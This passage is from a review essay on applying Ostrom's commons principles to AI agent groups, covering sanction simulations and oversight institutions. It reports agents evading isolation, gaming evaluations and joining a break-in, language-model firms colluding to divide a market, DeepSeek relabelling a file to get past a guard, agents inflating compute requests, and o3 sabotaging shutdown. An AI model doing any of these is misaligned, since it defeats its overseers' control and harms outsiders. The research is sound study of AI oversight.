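| 1 in 100 | 91% | 37% |
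| 1 in 10 | 20% | 65% |

Under heavy monitoring, all the honest groups ran out of resources before round 150, but dishonest groups did best with it. A group therefore needs to know roughly how honest its members are before it can decide how closely to watch them. In these simulations, the experimenters set the level of monitoring. Pitt and colleagues say that groups would need some way to learn about their own conditions and adjust, but the researchers had not yet built one.

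They conclude that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions, but the results don't support so strong a claim. Groups of obedient members did fine without monitoring, sanctions or appeals, and the experiments left out nested enterprises. The freedom to organise was present only because the simulation had no outside authority that could interfere. The results do show that, in this simulated world, a group with cheats and accidents did better with each rule it added.

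Later accounts by Pitt and his colleagues describe the logical rules as running directly as a program. But for the 2012 simulation, Pitt and his colleagues had rewritten the rules by hand in C++, an ordinary programming language, and they listed this as a limitation.

### Counterparts for all eight principles

Pitt and Mertzani match each of the first six principles to a type of software procedure, and the first six rows below mostly follow them. The right-hand column lists the assumptions each counterpart needs to do what the principle did in a village.

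| Ostrom's principle | Nearest counterpart among AI agents | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Access control: only admitted agents can make valid claims | An expelled agent can't return under a new name |
| Rules that suit the place, with fair burdens | Switching between a queue and rationing as the pool rises and falls | Agents can measure the pool and one another's contributions |
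| A say in the rules | Votes on how to allocate the resource | No operator can gain votes by copying its agent, and each agent votes for something it needs |
| Monitoring | A member agent that reads usage records and reports overuse | The records are complete and the monitor is honest |
| Graduated sanctions | Longer and longer suspensions, then expulsion | Losing access matters to the agent, and its record follows it |
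| Cheap, quick dispute settlement | Appeal to an arbiter agent | The arbiter is impartial and can tell an accident from a theft |
| Freedom to organise | Operators and platforms leave the agents' rules alone | Operators consent, and the group does no serious harm to outsiders |
| Nested enterprises | Small groups of agents inside larger ones that handle wider problems | The levels can settle conflicts between their rules |

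Several rows apply only if each agent has one identity and keeps it. Nobody in Törbel had to ensure this, because a villager could not vote as two people or come back as a stranger after the others had fined him.

The second and third rows leave out another difficulty, which concerns fairness. Ostrom's villagers could judge whether a rule was fair before agreeing to it. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, point out that simple software components have no concept of fairness, so a designer can't assume their votes will produce fair rules. Pitt and two other colleagues dealt with this by having agents rank one another's claims by several standards, including need, effort and equality, and vote on how much each standard should count. A single round could be very unfair, but over many rounds the allocation was fairer than under rationing, queueing or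 drawing lots.

The freedom to organise may be the hardest principle to carry over to AI agents. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of government for agents with different owners, points out that earlier projects all assumed a single owner who could impose rules at will. Under a single owner, agents make their own rules only as long as the owner lets them. When there are several owners, none of them can impose rules alone, but they all have to agree not to interfere.

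Pitt and Mertzani illustrate nested enterprises with rice farmers in Bali. Water is scarce, so neighbouring farmers do better if they plant at different times, but planting together leaves all the fields fallow at once, which starves the pests. Harvests are largest when planting is coordinated by water temples, which sit between the individual farming association and the whole river catchment. Pitt and Mertzani think large groups of agents will also need this middle level, but they have not yet worked out its rules.

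Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives a different list of counterparts to Ostrom's principles, one that leaves much more to people. His procedure for disputes includes a human override, and his final graduated sanction is to deactivate the AI system. *Governance by Design* (2026) finds that Ostrom's principles cover enforcement and collective decisions in agent societies well, but that none of them deals with how members acquire their values or how a group preserves them, which a village could leave to families and neighbours.

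### Two simulations of graduated sanctions

Graduated sanctions contributed a lot to the results of the 2012 simulation, but Pitt and colleagues compared them only with immediate expulsion. *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, including Pitt, tested milder alternatives. It was presented in 2023 at COINE, a workshop on norms and institutions for software agents.

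Ninety agents start at the bottom of a pit with 60 levels and must defeat an enemy on each level to climb to the next. An agent can attack, defend or cower. Cowering restores the agent's strength while others take the risk, so it is a form of free-riding. After each victory the agents share out weapons, shields and potions. The only penalty for breaking an agreement to fight is losing access to these supplies for a number of levels.

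If the penalty is too short, shirkers end up with weapons that they don't use. If it is too long, the group disarms members that it will need later. Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways of setting the length:

- Fixed: every offence brings the same penalty.
- Dynamic: the group's elected leader can add a level for an unusually healthy offender or take one off for an unusually weak one.
- Graduated: each repeat offence adds a level, up to a maximum.

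Where a new leader had to keep the old leader's penalties in force, fixed penalties worked best at a length of four levels and badly at seven or more. Groups with graduated penalties did better as the maximum rose to five levels, but raising it further made little difference. Blackledge and colleagues found the fixed, graduated and dynamic methods equally effective at the best length, about four levels. When penalties were too short, the dynamic method worked best.

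They nevertheless conclude that graduated sanctions are the optimal strategy. A better reading is that graduated sanctions are the safest choice for a group that doesn't know the right penalty length and might set it too high. This is partly because an agent has to serve penalties of one, two, three and four levels, ten levels in all, before it can receive a penalty of five. No agent got that far, so raising the maximum beyond four changes nothing.

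In both simulations, the designers built in graduated sanctions. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such sanctions would emerge on their own. Four agents each take between zero and five units from a commons. An agent gains 1 for each unit it takes, and every agent then loses 0.8 times the average harvest plus 0.05 times the square of that average. If everyone takes two units, each agent earns 2 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. If everyone takes five, each earns 5 − 4 − 1.25 = −0.25. But an agent that takes a third unit while the others take two gains 1 and loses only about 0.25 more, so selfish agents drift towards five.

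The agents learned by trial and error. In some versions they also generalised, so a bad result from taking five units made them warier of taking four. A simulated planner outside the group searched for the fines, up to 10, that would make the agents best off in total. In another version, two parties replaced the planner. They proposed fines, the agents voted, and the losing party revised its proposal before the next election.

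| Who set the fines | Fine for taking 3 | Fine for taking 4 | Fine for taking 5 | Lost welfare recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner, agents don't generalise | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91.3% |
| Planner, agents generalise | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 91.5% |
| Voters, agents generalise | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81.1% |

Only the second row comes close to what Zosh and colleagues mean by graduated sanctions, with small fines for small offences and much larger ones for the worst. When the planner could return the fines to the group, it switched to nearly the maximum fine for taking either four or five units, because harsh fines then cost the group nothing overall. It kept the fine for three units low because a heavy one would have deterred learning agents from taking two.

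The voters solved most of the problem, but with odd fines. They fined an agent more for taking three units than for taking four, and they fined it 2.7 for taking only one, even though that is less than the ideal amount. The elections stopped improving the rules once one party had a proposal that its rival couldn't beat, because the winner had no reason to change it.

This is a mixed result for self-governance. Agents that voted on their own rules recovered four-fifths of what they had lost through selfishness. But a planner outside the group produced the sanctions that most resembled Ostrom's, and the voting agents never arrived at them. The fines also depended only on the size of a single harvest, so the simulation did not test penalties that rise with repeat offences.

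### Selection between groups

There is also a more general argument that Ostrom's principles should work for agents other than people. *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) derives the principles from evolution. Free-riders do better than contributors within any group, but groups of contributors do better than groups of free-riders, so which type spreads depends on whether competition is stronger within groups or between them.

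Free-riders spread if every group has the same mix of contributors and free-riders, since no group then has an advantage over another. If each group instead contains only one type, free-riders have no contributors to exploit, and contributors spread. Monitoring and sanctions move a mixed group towards the second case by taking away what a free-rider gains at its neighbours' expense, so each member's success depends more on how well the whole group does.

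Wilson and colleagues explain that the argument holds for any process that makes successful strategies more common, including imitation and learning, not just genetic evolution. Harré extends the argument to firms that use AI agents. In his model, a set of rules spreads from firm to firm if it improves performance by more than it costs to run.

Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get one year in jail each, and two who defect get two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore always saves a year. The sanction adds a penalty for defecting that grows by 0.4 years with each defection on a player's record. With two defections on record, the penalty is 0.8 years, so defecting still means less time in jail. With three, it is 1.2 years, and cooperating is better whatever the other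 player does.

This explains how cooperation could spread among AI agents, but only cooperation within the group. Wilson and colleagues cite a theory that fierce competition between societies made some of them cooperative enough to become empires, which presumably harmed their neighbours. Agents selected for their group's success could likewise become very good at working together on something that harms outsiders.

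### Payoffs that the designer wrote

Critics can object that these simulations assume that members have something to lose, which is what makes Ostrom's principles work. A farmer in Castellón who paid a fine was worse off, but a simulated agent is worse off only because its designer defined a payoff and programmed the agent to pursue it.

In their standard game, Pitt and Mertzani chose payoffs that give an agent a strong reason to stay in a group that keeps it supplied. An agent needs an amount *q* of a resource and ends the round with *R*. Its payoff is *aq* + *b*(*R* − *q*) if it has enough and *aR* − *c*(*q* − *R*) if it falls short, where *a* is larger than *c* and *c* is larger than *b*. If *a*, *c* and *b* are 3, 2 and 1, an extra unit is worth 5 to an agent that is short and only 1 to one that has enough.

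In the 2012 simulation, too, Pitt and colleagues decided how many members would cheat and by how much, and they programmed suspended members so that they could become more obedient when they returned. Graduated sanctions did well partly because the simulated offenders could reform and the sanctions gave them time to do so.

One reply is that this is simply engineering. Pitt and Diaconescu say that their systems were never meant to model how human societies work. On this view, it is an advantage if a designer can write payoffs that make the rules effective. But this reply is most convincing when one designer controls all the agents, and that designer could just program them to obey. Pitt's original case was about open systems, where agents come from different owners who may have written quite different payoffs.

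A better reply is that penalties on an agent can matter because the people it represents bear them. Pitt and Diaconescu describe neighbours who put the electricity from their solar panels and wind turbines into a common pool and let software share it out. If the group suspends a household's agent for taking too much, the household loses power and has good reason to fix or replace the agent. Suspension itself causes this loss, so no one has to invent a separate penalty. However, while the group of agents does the routine checking, the household that corrects the agent is outside that group.

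Harré expects that AI systems that plan ahead will avoid penalties before they build up, even when the first ones are light. That would follow for an agent that pursues a known payoff over many rounds. But nobody writes out the payoffs for an agent built on a language model. Its training shapes what it tends to pursue, and only experiments with such agents can show whether a suspension or a fine changes their behavior.

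## The view that people must design and keep the institutions

Other researchers agree with Pitt that agents sharing resources need rules, monitoring and penalties, but they think people should write the rules and have the final say over them. They think software outside the group can enforce the rules day to day. Most of their evidence comes from agents built on language models, so it begins to fill the gap that Pitt's simulations left.

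### Aligned agents in harmful groups

Developers call an AI system aligned when it does what they and its users intend. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a group of aligned agents can still do collective harm. Current training mostly teaches a model to respond well to people. It doesn't settle how much of a shared budget an agent should leave for others, or what it should do when another agent takes too much.

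They therefore want researchers to test the "model-in-institution", meaning the same models under different rules, in different groups and with different resources. They focus on sanctions but are not asking for more punishment. A group also needs ways to make clear what a penalty is for, keep it proportionate, and reverse it.

Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) starts from an incident in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, but also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out more about how the tests worked.

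The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without anyone designing an institution for them, and can use this ability against outsiders. It is weaker evidence that institutions designed by people would have stopped them, because people had already decided to isolate these agents, and the isolation failed.

Törnberg proposes seven principles, drawing on Ostrom and on research into organisations and science. Four of them mainly concern how well a group works: members should contribute in return for what they take, separate bodies should do jobs that call for different judgements, reviewers should judge independently, and the group should reward criticism and correct its errors. The other three bear directly on oversight:

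- Accountable authority: explicit rules determine which agents may judge the others. Those agents record their reasons, and someone independent hears appeals.
- Human direction: people decide what the group is for and which risks are acceptable, and the agents decide how to pursue those goals.
- Adaptation: people compare different rules by experiment, watch for habits that the agents develop on their own, and oversee changes to the rules.

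In science, for example, a public body could choose research goals and pay for independently confirmed progress towards them, while agents choose the hypotheses and methods. Törnberg adds that because operators can copy or replace an agent, responsibility must rest with an identifiable person or organisation behind it.

Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. It applies five of the seven principles but leaves out human direction and adaptation, so it does not yet test the division of labour between people and agents that he recommends. He presents all seven as propositions to test.

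### A published graph of penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design. They expect capable agents to sometimes develop goals their developers did not intend, and some to hide this during testing. They therefore want safety to depend as little as possible on what goes on inside an agent. Their institution is separate software that monitors what agents do and changes what they can gain by it.

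The institution has four parts:

1. A graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. An agent can move from active to warned, for instance, and return to active after behaving well for long enough.
2. A manifest, which is a published file that software can read, states which conduct triggers each move and what penalty follows.
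3. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' public actions against the manifest and reports violations.
4. A program called the Controller moves the offender to its new standing and applies the penalty. It can make only the moves that the manifest lists, and a permanent log records each one.

People design the graph and choose the penalties. Human regulators can follow events on a dashboard, and they can inspect the manifest without access to the agents' code.

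The rules in the manifest follow a grammar that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. It breaks a rule into who it applies to, whether they must, may or must not do something, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens "or else". Without the "or else", the statement is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues class training and written instructions as norms, since an agent that ignores them faces no set penalty. People often follow norms anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have reliable equivalents of these motives, so they want to rely entirely on formal penalties.

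The penalty has to exceed what an agent gains by breaking the rule. If the agent gains 1 unit and the Oracle catches every violation, a fine of more than 1 is enough, but if the Oracle catches only one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 4.

This calculation covers an agent that breaks a rule alone, but the main danger Pierucci and colleagues describe is collusion. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule alone, while two agents that break it together gain 3 each. A fine of 2 that is always imposed deters an agent from acting alone, but leaves two agents that act together with a profit of 1 each. The designer therefore has to estimate what coalitions can gain, which is much harder than estimating what one agent can gain.

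The same problem weakens their argument about scale. They point out that checking every pair of agents for bad interactions becomes unmanageable, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900. They argue that a designer can instead check the graph once, however many agents join, and then track only each agent's standing. But checking the graph includes checking that penalties exceed gains, and the gains may change when more agents, or more capable ones, join.

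### Two firms that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the design on a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units across both, and prices fall as total output rises. The models have instructions to maximise long-run profit. They can't talk to each other, but they keep notes and see prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 past rounds.

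Both firms can do well if each leaves one product to the other, because each then has a market almost to itself and customers pay more. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models end up in this arrangement without anyone telling them to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, each firm's instructions included a fixed text that forbade collusion, dividing up the products, and holding back output to raise prices. The text warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but breaking the rules had no consequences.

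In the third condition, an Oracle, which was a program with fixed thresholds and no language model, checked for signs of market division, such as firms specialising too heavily or changing their output in step. The first penalty was a warning. Later penalties were fines of 35, 75 and eventually 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and the last resort was a temporary suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing properly again. Every round, each firm read a notice giving its own and its rival's standing, along with advice on how to recover.

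The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The score measures how far specialisation and market concentration exceed what they would be if each firm chose its most profitable response to the other's output. Each condition had 90 runs.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
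| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition had almost no effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score even rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the prohibition. Enforced rules lowered the score for all six pairings of models, three of which combined models from different companies.

The threat of punishment alone was not enough. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The penalties rose in steps, as Ostrom's principle requires, but a first fine was about a third of a round's profit, much harsher than the pennies farmers paid in Castellón.

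It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. In the enforced condition, firms received regular feedback and were told to diversify across products, while the written prohibition never changed. The researchers had tried several versions of the penalties in advance and kept one that worked well. A prohibition with the same feedback and advice, but no fines, would have made a fairer comparison.

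The Oracle's signals also overlapped with the final score, since both used specialisation and concentration. A firm that learned to keep those two measures low would look competitive even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and say this should be tested.

### Rules, guards and a confidential file

A written rule did much better in another experiment. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results from POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. In the main study, a planning agent at one organisation, Alpha, has a confidential file. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, can earn 10 points for the task, but the file may not go to Beta without approval unless its sensitive content has been removed with authorisation. Getting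 approval first reduces the 10 points to 9. Keeping the work inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the version.

Some scenarios included a loophole that let the agent relabel or reformat the file so that its current label permitted the transfer, although the original restriction still applied. Four language models each played 96 scenarios under each of six conditions, for 384 episodes per condition.

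| Condition | Violations | Tasks completed within the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No institution | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed rule, with the original permission shown | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

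The guards were programs that could block an action. All 22 violations under the first guard came from the loophole. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 relabelled a file because its current label blocked the transfer, then sent the file to Beta. Nobody had asked it to look for a way round the guard. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations and a Mistral model committed the other four. The models from Google and OpenAI committed none.

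The guard that checked the original permission and any later approval closed the loophole. It blocked prohibited actions in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent went on to finish the task safely. Under the detailed written rule, the agents never attempted a violation. Neither method let a violation through, but a written rule works only if every model follows it, whereas a guard that checks the right record can stop a model that tries to break the rule.

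The study does not show that written rules are better than guards. The detailed rule included an explanation that relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions. Agents under the first guard did not get this explanation, but they did learn that the guard checked the current label. So the two conditions differed in what the agents knew as well as in how the rules were enforced. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent.

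The written rule probably worked better here than in the market because agents gave up less by obeying it. An agent could ask for approval and lose one point out of ten, and the forbidden act was a single, recognisable step. In the market, firms had to give up profit round after round to obey, and the text that banned collusion also contained an instruction to maximise profit.

Although the study describes three agents, a single planning model made all the delegation choices. The software marked the task complete once the model handed the file to a suitable specialist, and the specialist made no decisions. The results are therefore evidence about how rules constrain one agent, and they can't show whether agents in a group would help one another get around a rule.

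In a smaller POLIS experiment, four agents each requested a share of 100 units of compute, and the system counted at most 30 units per request. Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 when they could see the limit. Among agents told to maximise the welfare of the whole group, this happened in 16 of 256 decisions when the limit was visible and 2 of 256 when it was hidden. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. The effect is small, but it shows that publishing a limit can encourage agents to ask for more than they need.

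### How designers can get the rules wrong

If institutions matter this much, bad ones can do a lot of damage. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) measured that damage by changing one rule of a game at a time while keeping everything else the same. In the game, three agents hold resources and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, the rule determines which of them the game eliminates.

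Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. Under a rule that eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, the two richer agents can give nothing in the first round and let the poorest be eliminated. They still have 11 units between them, enough to reach the target later, but they could have reached it in the first round and saved everyone.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models, varying the resources, the target and which of five rules applied. The share of agents eliminated differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between the best and worst rules, depending on the model. This supports the claim that institutions shape what agents do, but it also makes the designer's job look harder, because the safest rule for one model was the most dangerous for others. Eliminating the richest agent after a failed round was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most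 dangerous for four of the other models.

Small changes in wording also affected the agents' behaviour. With GPT-5.1, Chen kept the payoffs identical and changed only whether the rule said that the poorest agent would bear the loss. In a single round, the group eliminated the poorest agent 22 per cent of the time when the rule left this out and 81 per cent of the time when the rule included it. Over repeated rounds, leaving it out only delayed the targeting, because the agents worked out the rule from which agents were eliminated.

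Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit the place, therefore seems to have a counterpart here, that rules should suit the models. This is a problem for anyone hoping to write one institution and reuse it. Pierucci and colleagues expect graphs to work with any kind of agent because graphs rely only on visible behaviour, but Chen's results suggest that a designer should retest an institution whenever an operator replaces the model.

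Even well-chosen rules have limits. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the ICML position paper, describes two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can punish an agent that contributes nothing, but if nobody can verify how hard an agent is trying, each can make little effort and still satisfy the contract.

Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is always lost when self-interested agents work under rules that can't distinguish between situations calling for different actions. The proof assumes that in some of those situations no rule can make the best outcome stable, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues think it usually does, because no rule-writer can foresee or verify everything.

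Their remedy is to build agents that each maximise their own payoff plus a weight, λ, times the group's total payoff. If slacking gains an agent 1 and lowers the group's total by 2, this sum changes by 1 − 2λ, so the agent stops slacking once λ is above one half. In their simulations, which include a shared resource, groups of such agents did better than groups of selfish agents, both with and without contracts.

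This conflicts with Pierucci and colleagues' plan to rely on formal penalties alone, and it gives people more to do, since developers would have to shape the agents' values as well as write the rules. They would also need a way to certify those values, because selfish agents can exploit generous ones.

### Whether this counts as self-governance

Neither the market institution nor the POLIS rules are self-governance in Ostrom's sense, because the agents made none of the rules. The market institution had monitoring and graduated sanctions, but the firms had no vote on the fines. The Oracle was also not accountable to the firms, and such accountability was the condition most closely linked to success in the case studies.

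The arrangement is closer to the distant, error-prone agency in Ostrom's meadow. But in the simulated market, the Oracle could see every firm's exact output, so it avoided most of that agency's errors. The POLIS guard did worse because it checked the wrong label. How well outside enforcement works therefore depends on the quality of the records, and real agents may leave worse records than simulated ones.

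The market experiment also provides this view's best argument against leaving the rules to the agents. Everyone in Ostrom's villages wanted members to cooperate, but the two firms in the market were already cooperating at their customers' expense. If the firms had applied Ostrom's principles themselves, they might have formed an effective cartel by setting clear boundaries between their products, watching each other for cheating and punishing any firm that lowered its prices. Ostrom chose cases in which users could not do major harm to anyone else, so her evidence gives no reason to expect that a self-governing group will protect outsiders.

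Törnberg answers the charge that this view abandons Ostrom altogether by pointing to Ostrom's later work, which distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily activity, such as whose turn it is to take water. Collective-choice rules settle how a group makes and changes its operational rules. Constitutional rules decide who takes part in those choices and what authority they have. Ostrom also accepted that members of a self-governing group usually make many of their rules but not all. Törnberg proposes that people keep authority over purposes and constraints, and that agents act within them without asking permission at every step.

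This is a fair reading of Ostrom, but the experiments did not test the arrangement it describes. Valencia's farmers lived under a king and still wrote their own rules about water. The agents in the market and in POLIS chose only how much to produce or where to send a file, and the researchers set all the rules. To show that agents can govern themselves within limits set by people, an experiment would have to let them write and revise some of the operational rules. Other researchers have begun to try this.

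Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would want people involved even if those experiments went well. They accept that capable AI systems might eventually design and run institutions themselves, but they argue that people should have a say in the values built into these institutions as long as people bear the consequences of the agents' actions.

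## The view that AI agents lack the stakes and identity the conditions assume

Both views so far rely on penalties to change what agents do, whether agents or people write the rules. A third view is that penalties worked in Ostrom's villages because the villagers had a stake and a lasting identity, both of which an AI agent may lack. A stake is something a person could lose and would act to keep. A lasting identity links a person's past conduct to how others treat them now, and is hard to escape.

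Ostrom noted that the people in her cases were settled. Families farmed the same plots beside the same neighbours year after year and expected their children and grandchildren to inherit the land, so a reputation for keeping promises was worth protecting. According to *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000), users are more likely to organise when, among other things, they depend on the resource for a major part of their livelihood, care enough about future benefits, and trust others to keep their promises.

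Dependence matters because making rules takes work. In Ostrom's account, users weigh the benefits of better rules against the time and effort of agreeing on them, changing their habits, and monitoring afterwards. Someone who gets little from the resource won't find this worthwhile. An agent that needs a shared budget for one afternoon's job is in much the same position.

As a set of premises, the argument goes like this:

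1. Ostrom's conditions restrain people who depend on the resource, expect to go on using it, and can't escape what their neighbours know about them.
2. An AI agent may not depend on the resource, may not exist next week, and may be able to return under a new name.
3. A group of AI agents could therefore adopt all eight conditions and still overuse what it shares.

Törnberg supports the identity part of the second premise. He expects copying, replacement and changing identities to weaken reputation and make sanctions harder to enforce.

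The first premise needs a qualification. Ostrom did not think a settled life was enough, since all the lasting groups she studied also put effort into monitoring and penalties. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018) point out in *Modelling Enduring Institutions* that rules can help create the conditions for cooperation, for example by spreading information about members' conduct or making it less attractive to leave. A group of agents might therefore be able to create some of the conditions that a village already had.

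### When restraint pays

Powers and colleagues give three requirements for self-interested agents to cooperate over repeated rounds. The agents must value future payoffs, must not know when their dealings will end, and must know enough about how the others have behaved. A simple inequality shows how these requirements combine with a penalty. An agent does at least as well by keeping to the rules if

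g ≤ p[s + δL/(1 − δ)]

Here g is what the agent gains from one violation, p is the chance that someone detects it, and s is the immediate penalty. L is what the agent loses in each later round because others now treat it worse, for instance by giving it a smaller share. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next round counts compared with this one. Losing L in every later round therefore counts as a total loss of δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

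Suppose a violation gains 10, the chance of detection is 0.5, the penalty is 4, the later loss is 2 a round, and δ is 0.9. The later losses add up to 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. An agent that is caught therefore loses 22, which makes the expected loss 11. That is more than the gain of 10, so the agent does better by not committing the violation.

The penalty accounts for only 2 of that expected loss of 11, and future losses account for the other 9. This may help explain why Castellón's guards were able to rely on fines of a few pennies.

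If the agent can shed its record after each violation, the future term becomes zero, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the agent does better by breaking the rule. To deter it, the group would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 20. Better monitoring alone would not be enough, because even certain detection would mean a loss of only 4. If penalties don't matter to the agent at all, no value of s will deter it.

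An agent can also lose its future without hiding anything. We can read δ as the chance of another round. At 0.9, the agent can expect nine more rounds on average. At 0.5 it can expect one more, and the expected loss in the example drops to 3. Restraint fails once δ falls below about 0.89. If the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to hold back in it. Bad behaviour in the second-to-last round then can't make the last round any worse, so the reason for restraint disappears there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

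In one of Ostrom's Japanese cases, villagers raised the chance of detecting cheating when the gain from it rose. A severe drought in Shiwa made stealing water so tempting, for the guards as well as the other farmers, that all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended.

The inequality leaves out people's stake in the resource itself, which restrained villagers in Yamanaka, another village. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone there broke the forest rules by sneaking in at night to cut trees above the allowed size. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet out of sympathy, so offenders had little to fear. They still tried to limit what they took because they wanted the forest to survive. An agent lacks that stake if neither it nor anyone it works for will need the resource again.

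### Whether an agent can have a stake

If nothing mattered to an agent, it would have no reason to break the rules either. If it is tempted to take extra compute, the compute must help it do something, and others can threaten to obstruct that. It is therefore hard to claim that AI agents have no stakes at all while also worrying that they will overuse a commons.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop a version of this reply in *How to Count AIs*. An agent that meets an obstacle tries another route, and one that finds a tool slow or expensive looks for a substitute. A penalty that hinders the agent's goal is another such obstacle. Responding to obstacles doesn't require feelings, and they point out that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. On their account, a penalty works if it hinders the agent's goal and the agent finds out about it. They expect money,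 energy and above all compute to give others leverage over agents, because an agent can't pursue any goal without compute.

But a given agent's goals are hard to know. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reward it for responses they like and penalise it for ones they don't. They also reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, which teaches it to persist when an approach fails. The operator and the user then add their own instructions. Arbel and colleagues argue that the resulting goals are not a copy of anyone's intentions. If so, a group setting a penalty can only estimate how much the agent gains from a violation and how much it would lose from the penalty.

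Some evidence suggests that models act to keep running. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models also care about their copies. But o3 resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", and a stake that changes with the wording of an instruction is a poor basis for penalties.

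A narrower version of the stakes argument still holds, because the gain from a violation and the loss from a penalty may fall on different jobs. An agent that takes extra compute finishes today's job sooner, while a suspension next week delays another job, perhaps for another user. Today's agent has no reason to care about the later job unless its training or instructions gave it one. Only experiments can show how often agents do care. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions did not change the sanctioned agent's behaviour in one simulated society, where a single agent with a provocative prompt committed most of the crimes.

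### Which agent a sanction falls on

A village knows whom it is fining, but it is often unclear what counts as the same AI agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "instance" to mean roughly one chat session, with a particular user and history of interaction. Under this definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once, each with a different history.

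Suppose a group suspends an agent for taking too much compute. What the suspension achieves depends on what the operator does:

- Copying: the operator has ten copies of the agent running. The suspension stops one of them, and the other nine carry on with the same goal.
- Resetting: the operator clears the agent's memory. The suspension still stops it from using the compute, but it no longer knows what it did wrong.
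- Replacement: the operator puts a different model behind the same account. The new model serves a suspension for something it didn't do. By the same route, a careless model can take over a careful one's good name.
- Shared weights: weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Agents of rival operators may run on the same weights. Suspending one leaves the same tendencies at work in the others, and suspending them all penalises agents that behaved well.

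Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. In another version, each twin is satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, so Anna confesses to everything to let Betty carry on. To deter the twins, a court has to treat them as two people in the first version and as one in the second. Sanctions on AI agents likewise have to be targeted by goal. Ten copies working towards one goal are a single target, even if each has its own account, and two copies with different users may need separate treatment.

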